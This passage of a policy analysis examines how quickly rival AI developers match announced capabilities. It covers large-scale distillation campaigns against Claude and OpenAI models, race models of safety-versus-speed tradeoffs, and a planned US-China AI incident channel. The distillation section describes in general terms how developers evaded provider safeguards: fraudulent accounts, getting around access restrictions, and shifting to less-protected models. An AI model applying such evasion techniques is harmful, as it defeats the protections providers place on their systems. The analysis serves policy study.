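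The lag roughly limits how much time a government message could save a rival that has already heard the public news. Followers that had heard the news typically took about 3 to 8 months to catch up. If the next follower would take as long, a message on the day of the announcement could save it at most 3 to 8 months. It would save the full amount only if the follower could then match the capability at once. A message about a capability that is still secret could save more, because the rival has not yet heard the public news.

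## Copying from model outputs, and what happened when access tightened

When a leading developer announces a model, its rivals all hear the news at about the same time. If the developer also releases the model, rivals can train on its answers. Some Chinese developers also rent American chips in foreign data centres. A rival with only the news might therefore need longer than the 3 to 8 months that followers typically take. In the second half of 2026, American companies and the US government cut back both kinds of access while the announcements stayed public, which gives a rough test of how much the news alone helps rivals.

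### Why a stronger model makes training cheaper

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute on problems that a model rarely solves. If the model succeeds once in 200 attempts, it has to write about 200 solutions to get one right, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A teacher model that solves the same problem half the time produces a correct solution in about two attempts, and the student model can imitate every step of it. The student's developer also avoids many of the failed experiments that went into building the teacher, and can use the teacher to grade answers or write practice problems.

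Anthropic considers written-out reasoning the most valuable output to copy for training, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Its Claude models now summarise their reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), by Anson Ho, tries to estimate how much distillation saves. It considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods or distilling their models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined. A technique offsets that gap only if it helps the poorer developer much more than the richer one.

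Distillation was the only approach that Ho thought clearly did so. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9%. The savings also depended heavily on the test. Distillation cut the basic-training computation needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH.

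Ho tentatively concluded that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. To reason well in many settings, a model probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

A saving well short of tenfold could still matter a lot. In the earlier invented example, where the cost of a capability halves every five months, a fourfold saving would let a developer with a fixed budget reach it ten months sooner.

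### Followers that had little more than the news

Ho also looked at what followers can do without the leader's model. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold knowing only the broad outline of DeepMind's design. DeepMind didn't publish the details until the day the team's own paper came out. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it, scoring 80.3% against 90.2% on a measure of how well predicted shapes fit the real ones. Ho estimates that it used about half as much training computation.

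Ho had also heard that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. This is hearsay, but if it is true, Anthropic must already have had nearly everything it needed.

He doubted that replication could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a developer that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs. This is some evidence against the view, expressed at the 2025 Shixiang discussion, that a follower skips most of the leader's trial and error.

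### The accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said it had watched MiniMax's campaign most closely, because MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had only announced it.

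OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting model outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers of copying from model outputs. The table compares Anthropic's February counts with those in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Each figure is a minimum.

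| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
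| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, but they cover such different periods that the ranking can mislead. DeepSeek's count averages about 860,000 a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate.

Some of the exchanges were not training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant.

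The US government also made accusations. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In September three security agencies accused six companies of distillation and dated DeepSeek's campaign to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies said DeepSeek's campaign was meant to generate training data for R1.

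On 30 September OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a smaller operation aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one organisation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users were linked to Moonshot.

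In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that a growing group of OpenAI's customers were Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, that hoped to extract the capabilities of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released Astra only in early September.

### The answers, and how much to believe

In July, Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited original changes to the model's architecture. The denial came before Anthropic and OpenAI published their accounts in September, and it concerned why K3 performs well, not whether Moonshot's staff had collected Claude's outputs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in July that it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had trained on his company's outputs. DeepSeek had already told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying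 reasoning examples from OpenAI. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October.

OpenAI and Anthropic have interests here too. They compete with the companies they accuse, and *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin Global, reports that both strongly backed the US investigation. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that people wrongly take Chinese developers' rapid progress as evidence that the limits don't work, when much of that progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Its case for the limits is stronger if people believe its claims about distillation.

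Anthropic can see the requests it receives and can probably identify who sent them from patterns in accounts and payments. It knows much less about which models a rival later trained on the answers and how much the answers helped. The counts are therefore better evidence that the campaigns took place than that they explain any particular model's capabilities.

The claim about Kimi K3 and Fable illustrates the difference. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. Five or six weeks is long enough to fine-tune a model on Fable's answers, but much too short to design and train a model of K3's size, reportedly the largest open-weight model at the time. In its September report, Anthropic described a batch of requests from Moonshot that went overwhelmingly to its Opus models, and it described only Z.ai as targeting Fable. Kratsios may have had information that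 Anthropic did not publish. Even so, Fable's outputs could account for only the last stage of K3's training.

The American accusation matters more for R1. If DeepSeek was training on American models' outputs in late 2024, then the 130 days it took to match o1 in mathematics partly reflect that access, and R1, the best-known case of fast matching, is weaker evidence of how much an announcement helps rivals.

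### How much data a follower needs

Rough arithmetic suggests that even the small campaigns could have been useful. Ho cites a guess by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that an exchange contains around 10,000 tokens. At that length, Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges would contain 4 billion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 trillion. OpenAI's 16,000 suspicious requests would contain only 160 million, even if every attempt had succeeded.

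Even if American companies' defences cut copying by a very large percentage, rivals could still collect a lot of data. If Alibaba's total fell by 99%, it would still have about 15 billion tokens, nearly four times what DeepSeek used.

The comparison has a weak point, because DeepSeek used its 4 billion tokens mainly to teach small models to solve problems with checkable answers. Teaching a very large model to carry out long tasks with software tools, the goal of most of the 2026 campaigns, may take far more data. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in these skills from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it has not said how many fewer.

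### Tighter access to models and chips

Anthropic announced on 12 October that, because of its new safeguards, distillers were extracting "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens from Claude, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic.

These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they cover only the extraction from Claude that Anthropic can detect. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

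A follower that loses access to Claude can try another model. Anthropic says that Z.ai, while preparing its GLM-5.3 model, gave up on copying Fable's ability to carry out cyberattacks because the safeguards made the results worse. Z.ai's employees then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model, which they judged less well protected. The Information's report on Astra, published the same month as Anthropic's announcement, fits the same pattern. A 99% drop at one company could therefore mean a much smaller drop in the total data Chinese developers collect. The cybersecurity columnist Tom Uren was already pessimistic about stopping such copying in July, in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

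The restriction on chips came later. On 19 November a US Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences for giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from late November, contains the most detailed account of the consequences, based on unnamed people familiar with the companies:

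- Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so. One source said that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
- Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost overseas computing entirely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027.

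Most of Z.ai's delay came before the chip rule took effect. The rule had been in force for about a week when Reuters published, so it can explain a forecast of further delay better than it can explain a deadline already missed. Tom's Hardware made the connection more directly than Reuters, attributing Z.ai's later schedule to reduced access to advanced chips.

GLM-5.5 was also much larger than Z.ai's existing model, with about 3 trillion parameters against 750 billion, so it could easily have been late even without new restrictions. In the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on the smaller model, and claimed that a new design let it perform like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

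### Where the nine months come from

A November article in Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models may fall nine months behind. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, and projects that the gap would grow to "an estimated nine months" if restrictions on distillation slowed Chinese developers further. The article gives no source for the nine-month figure, and nobody had measured a lag that long after the restrictions, so the figure is best treated as a journalist's conditional forecast.

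The forecast is plausible, since CAISI had already placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind in the spring, before most of the new restrictions. A nine-month lag on a test like CAISI's would be hard to distinguish from no change, but on Epoch's general index, where the average lag was four to six months, it would be a clear increase.

The same article treats Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by 6 to 7 months as a measure of overall capability, but Epoch measured only cyber capability. The estimate is also a poor measure of what happens when access tightens, because Anthropic alleges that Z.ai managed to collect cyber data from American models for GLM-5.3. If Anthropic is right, Z.ai achieved that lag with distillation.

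A slower release schedule could by itself lengthen the average lag to 9 months. Suppose each new model is 3 months behind the frontier on the day it comes out. If a developer releases a model every 6 months, its lag grows from 3 months to 9 before the next release and averages 6. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows from 3 months to 15 and averages 9. The increase would be smaller for Chinese developers as a group, since they release at different times and put out minor updates in between.

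### What a wider gap would show

Suppose careful measurement in 2027 finds that Chinese developers' lag has grown from 6 months to 9, while American companies still announce their models publicly. If nothing else had changed, access to model outputs and chips had been saving about 3 months for followers that already knew about the announcements, and the announcements alone were not enough to keep the old pace. The measurement would still not show how much time the announcements saved, since the same followers might have taken 10 months or 30 without them.

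Stronger safeguards and tighter chip rules arrived within a few months of each other in 2026, so even if rivals clearly slowed down, it would be hard to tell how much each contributed. Their effects also take time to appear. Models released in the autumn could be trained on data their developers had collected by July, so the safeguards may mainly affect models trained later.

The gap may also have been widening already. In April, before most of the restrictions, Ho quoted Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, as saying that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Ho expected American companies' spending on data centres to grow faster than China's, and thought that leading developers might soon use their best models to speed up their own research. Either would lengthen followers' lags even without account blocks. The November scores on the Artificial Analysis index can't settle the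 matter, since the leaders had improved and the tests had changed.

The timing of the restrictions also makes their effect hard to judge. American officials and companies tightened access partly because Chinese models had done so well, most prominently Kimi K3 in July. Followers look closest to the frontier just after a strong release, so the gap would have widened somewhat by November even without the restrictions.

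The people explaining the delays also have motives. A Chinese company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame Washington rather than its own engineering, and Anthropic and OpenAI benefit if their defences appear to work. Both sides have reason to give the same explanation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Comparing developers with different exposure would separate these causes better than a single average. Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas providers, while DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If the chip rule matters most, Moonshot should slow down more, although switching hardware could also delay DeepSeek.

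Chinese developers can also be compared with American developers of open-weight models, who read the same announcements but don't face the chip rule. Tom's Hardware reports that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index in November. That matched the score of an Alibaba model, of the kind people run on their own computers, that had been out for several months. One pair of small models is very little evidence. But if Chinese developers kept losing ground to American followers as well as to the leaders, the leaders' faster progress could not fully explain it, and lost access would become a more likely explanation.

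Claude Mythos Preview is the closest example of a capability that rivals knew about but could not copy from its outputs. Rivals knew about it from April, but Anthropic never opened the model to the general public and has seen no attempts to distill it. The example is imperfect because GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did release, completed the same simulated attack a month later.

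## What race models say about telling a rival where you stand

News of a competitor's capabilities can change how hard a rival works and how many precautions it skips, even if the news reveals nothing about method. Economists and political scientists study this effect with models of a race in which precautions slow competitors down. They leave copying out of the models and examine whether the race becomes more dangerous when competitors know how capable the others are.

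### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

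A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Each team picks the level of safety that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. That level depends on what the teams know. With two teams, and with safety never going above 1:

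- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose *s* = *µ*/2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*e* + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the other team.

Suppose capabilities run from 0 to 2, enmity is 1, and the two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.1. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows that its rival is close and would take almost any risk to win. To stay ahead, it has to cut its safety level to 0.1, where the rival could draw level only by abandoning every precaution. The chance of disaster rises to 90%.

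Now suppose the capabilities are 1.6 and 0.4. With private information, the leader can't rule out a strong rival, so it sets its precautions at 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. With public information, it knows the rival can't catch up even by taking no precautions, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero.

Whether publicity helps on average depends on how often each situation arises. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

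| What the two teams know | *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | *µ* = 1.44, *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Own capability only | 33% | 56% | 49% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% | 49% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams don't know their own strength, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Leading developers now test their models constantly and compare them with everyone else's, which leaves a choice between the second and third rows.

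There, public information is worse in the first column and better in the second, where the teams are less hostile and skill counts for less. With private information, the main danger is that both teams are weak, since the winner is then weak too, whereas with public information the danger is that the teams are close in skill. As *µ* grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so secrecy becomes safer.

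### Decisiveness

In that model the higher score always wins, so a lead of 0.01 is worth as much as a lead of 1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its two-state race, a state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−*md*), where *e* here is the mathematical constant and *m* is the race's decisiveness. At *m* = 0 each state has an even chance, whatever the lead. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 99% at *m* = 50.

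Luck weakens the incentive to cut corners on safety. If two equally capable states know they are equal and enmity is at its maximum, each cares only about its own success. When both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of success, meaning that it wins with a system that works. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its system works only 90% of the time. At *m* = 1, the cut raises its chance of winning to 52% but lowers its chance of success to 47%. At *m* = 6, where luck matters less, the same cut raises its chance of success to 58%.

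Its rival reasons the same way, so both cut safety until neither gains from cutting further. In this symmetric case they end up at a safety level of 2/*m*, or at full safety if *m* is 2 or less. At *m* = 6 that is one third, which leaves a 67% chance of disaster. In the older model, two equal teams with public capabilities would abandon safety altogether.

When capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart therefore compete less, but states that learn they are close may cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information, where each state knows only its own capability, only when *m* is above 6. A race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous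 than one with private information.

With *µ* = 1.44, the average gap between two randomly drawn states is 0.48. In a race with *m* = 6, a state with that lead would win about 95% of the time if it took the same precautions as its rival. So public information becomes the greater danger roughly when an average lead almost guarantees a win.

The illustration also uses values at which the older model gives almost exactly the same risk for private and public information, as the last column of the table shows. A different *µ* or level of enmity could move the crossover far from 6, so 6 isn't a constant that applies to AI.

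Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser, too, can cause a disaster, for instance by testing its own version of the technology. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so it takes fewer precautions, whatever it knows about its rival. This version fits AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since followers have typically matched leaders within months and then run their own systems.

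### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. A truthful and credible account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented much of the build-up.

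The boast changed how much the Americans were willing to spend, though it contained nothing about how to build a missile. Cottier thought GPT-3 had a similar effect on Google and DeepMind. The formal model can't represent this kind of effect because it fixes each state's budget and capability in advance and lets a state change only how it divides its effort between safety and speed. The case supports the general idea that beliefs about a rival drive a race, but it doesn't test the model's explanation of how they do so.

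The Soviet launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, is closer to a capability announcement. The United States had its own satellite programme but had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. He made it one after the launch, and the first American satellite reached orbit less than four months later.

That lag is about as short as the one between o1 and R1, and the size of the speed-up is just as uncertain. The Americans were already well advanced, so the news probably moved the date by some months at most. The other two cases Emery-Xu and colleagues use are South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which did not set off a race with its rivals, and the many states that stayed out of a nuclear race they knew they would lose. All four cases illustrate the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues already had it in mind when they chose them.

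### A rival that doubts the warning

In these models information is always true and everyone believes it. A rival may distrust a warning about danger, though, because the sender may want the rival to believe it and slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, focuses on this suspicion. In its model, two competing laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

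An invented example shows why suspicion matters. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of system is dangerous, and would fund the safety project only if the chance were above 50%. It expects the sender to give a warning whenever the danger is real. If it thinks the sender would also give the same warning 10% of the time when there is no danger, then receiving the warning raises its estimate to 71%, and it funds the project. If it thinks the sender would do so 60% of the time, its estimate rises only to 29%, and it does not fund the project.

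The conference paper finds that a laboratory may wait for too high a level of risk before acting, because it fears losing its place in the race, so even a compelling warning fails to trigger a joint response. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, because hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its old state when conditions change. The paper also finds that a laboratory can undermine trust in everything it shares if it discloses only its most alarming evidence to make the danger look worse. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

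That last condition is awkward for a sender. A rival that can nearly check the evidence probably has a similar system or will soon have one. A rival far behind would learn the most from the news but has the least reason to believe it. A rival may also accept that the system exists, since a boastful competitor would say so anyway, but dismiss the danger as an exaggeration. It would then have a reason to work faster and no new reason to be careful.

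Even a rival that fully accepts the danger may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone of the risk. If the winner takes nearly everything, players who come to see the technology as more dangerous still face the same pressure to deploy it first, and some beliefs about themselves and their rivals lead them to deploy it sooner. In that model, a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

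The conference paper is about laboratories and the warning-shot model is about a disaster, so neither directly covers a government's message. Their logic still applies to two rival states, because it requires only that the sender has a stake in the answer and that there is a prize for going first.

### Knowledge that flows to the follower

The models so far treat capability as fixed, so no message can raise it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, a follower advances through both its own research and diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so a follower learns more from the leader when it is far behind and almost nothing when it has nearly caught up.

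Gan distinguishes the calendar lag, the look-back measure that benchmark trackers use, from the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. In Gan's model, the leader begins six months ahead by calendar lag, but the follower's catch-up time is 12 months. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the follower takes twice as long because it moves at half the leader's speed.

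1. Measure the gap as 6 units, and let the follower advance 1 unit a month while both are moving. It is six months behind.
2. Of that 1 unit, 0.2 comes from the follower's own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which closes about 13% of the gap each month.
3. The leader stops. After about four months the follower has closed half the gap, but diffusion now brings it only 0.4 units a month, so its speed has fallen to 0.6.
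4. The second half takes about eight months, because the follower relies more and more on its own slow research.

In Gan's full model, where both sides speed up as their AI systems help with research, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated this share from assumptions rather than measuring it. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked out how much diffusion would make the two consistent. With the same lag, diffusion's share would be 41% if catching up took 7.6 months and zero if it took 6 months.

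Benchmarks give a rough estimate of the lag, and six months is within their range. The catch-up time is much harder to observe because no leader has stopped. The 81% therefore depends almost entirely on a judgement about how long catching up would take if one did.

Diffusion in this model also combines published methods, copied outputs, staff who change jobs and the news that something works. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the model were right and news made up half of what a follower learned from the leader, keeping the leader's results secret would delay the follower by only about three months.

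A country that tells a rival exactly how capable its best system is can also leave the rival with a poor idea of how quickly things could change. If both countries agree to pause, their capabilities stay where they are but their stocks of chips keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that secretly restarted would catch up. Gan calculates that the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Under his assumptions about what each country values, they can keep the pause going voluntarily for 18.9 months. That rises to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and they never pause if it costs twice as much.

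*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, covers the opposite extreme from secrecy. In its model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months at a coordinated pace. If every laboratory published its findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace on their own, since none could get ahead by hurrying. This is consistent with the result that close rivals cut corners when they can see each other, because seeing how far along a rival is doesn't remove the prize for being first, as receiving everything the rival knows would.

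### The inputs nobody has measured

In the older models, one unit of capability equals the speed a team gains by dropping every precaution. To use a lag measured in months, one would first divide it by the number of months that dropping every precaution would save.

A six-month lead can go with a safe race or a very dangerous one, depending on how much time a developer would save by dropping every precaution. Suppose information is public, enmity is at its maximum and the higher score always wins. If dropping every precaution would save three months, the lead equals 2 units, and the leader can be completely safe and still win. If it would save 12 months, the lead equals half a unit, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If it would save 24 months, the chance is 75%.

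Nobody seems to have measured that saving. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it, which gives a very rough idea of how long precautions before a release can take. But the company surely used the time for other work too, and the figure leaves out precautions during training.

Decisiveness is no easier to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confidently the people involved forecast progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing their results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast the completion date fairly accurately, and they invested heavily.

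For AI, the same test gives mixed results. Developers can predict fairly well what a larger training run will do, which suggests high decisiveness. But DeepSeek tried tree search and process reward models without success, and Google was slow to see the significance of GPT-3, which suggests that luck and judgement also matter.

If AI development has no finish line, being first is worth less than race models assume, and there is less to gain from cutting corners to get there. OpenAI was the first to reach o1's level, but four months later competitors had matched that level in mathematics, and OpenAI had won no permanent prize. The models would fit much better if a system someday improved itself faster than rivals could follow. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution readers against changing their views too much because of any one model, including the paper's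 own.

The division into private and public information also doesn't fit AI companies well, because rivals can test a released model but not an unreleased one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by letting others observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. Each developer therefore sees slightly outdated capabilities when it looks at its rivals, and may think it is further ahead than it is.

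Finally, in the public case each side learns where the other stands. When one government sends another a message, only the recipient learns something about the gap, unless it replies. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues solve this one-way case, and it isn't obvious whether the recipient would relax, race or assume that the sender had left something out.

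## How much a government warning would add to what rivals know

The United States and China have agreed to open a channel that might carry such a message. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted. Xi Jinping arrived at the White House on 24 September, and after his visit both governments announced that they would set up the channel.

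### What the channel covers

The White House and the Chinese State Council made nearly identical announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", and the State Council promised one for "AI incidents". (SI, for super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Neither government has publicly defined an incident. They also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, led by Bessent and He. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had already held a first session, according to *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* (Global Times).

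The details remained unsettled for weeks. On 3 October, Brown's Axios article *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system as a planned US proposal. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected a direct channel for either nation to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

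A week later, Bessent and He were due to discuss the channel again in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) said their talks had produced few tangible results. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) said no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

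Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The AI result that Bessent presented the next day was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI systems make. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* doesn't mention the incident channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Neither appears to have announced by then that the incident channel was running.

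It might not carry a capability warning, because nearly all the examples that analysts gave VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, are events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected alerts when an AI agent breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, a company has had no incident if it discovers in a test that its model could shut down a hospital and does not release it. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson came closest to including such a case. One of her categories was accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research, which might cover a dangerous skill that nobody meant to train.

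The dialogue could more easily cover the subject. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports Bessent's remark that future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Governments that compare their tests also show each other which abilities they are looking for. Unless the two sides include capability thresholds in the channel's rules, a capability warning would more likely go through the dialogue or ordinary diplomacy.

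### The argument that a warning adds little

Whichever way the message travels, there is a simple argument for not worrying much about what it gives away:

1. When a developer announces a new capability, rivals match it within months.
2. Rivals that match it so quickly either knew already that it was possible or learned so soon after the leader did.
3. A warning tells a rival only that the capability exists.
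4. So a warning tells the rival little that it would not know anyway, and does little to bring forward the rival's own version.

The first premise is roughly right for the best Chinese developers, which are between a few months and about nine months behind on most benchmarks. However, Meta took 16 months to match GPT-4, and any list of recent matches leaves out the slowest cases. The record for dangerous capabilities is shorter and consists mainly of cyber tests.

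The second premise combines two claims. If rivals already know what is possible, a warning is redundant whenever it arrives, but if they learn it from the leader's announcement, a warning is redundant only once the announcement is out or about to come out. The lags can't show that rivals already know which secret capabilities are possible, because almost all of the lags come from capabilities that developers made public. A rival that took four months to match a public result might have needed four years if the leader had kept quiet.

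The third premise depends on how the government words its warning. It could reveal a detail about the method, either through carelessness or to make the warning credible, and rivals could infer from any warning that the capability is worth having.

The conclusion therefore holds for a capability that is already public, if the warning contains nothing new. For a capability that is still secret, whether it holds depends on why rivals have matched announced capabilities so quickly.

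### Two readings of a short lag

A rival that quickly matches an announced capability may already have been working on the same idea, and would have finished at about the same time anyway. Or it may have had the staff, chips and base model but doubted that the goal was achievable until the announcement.

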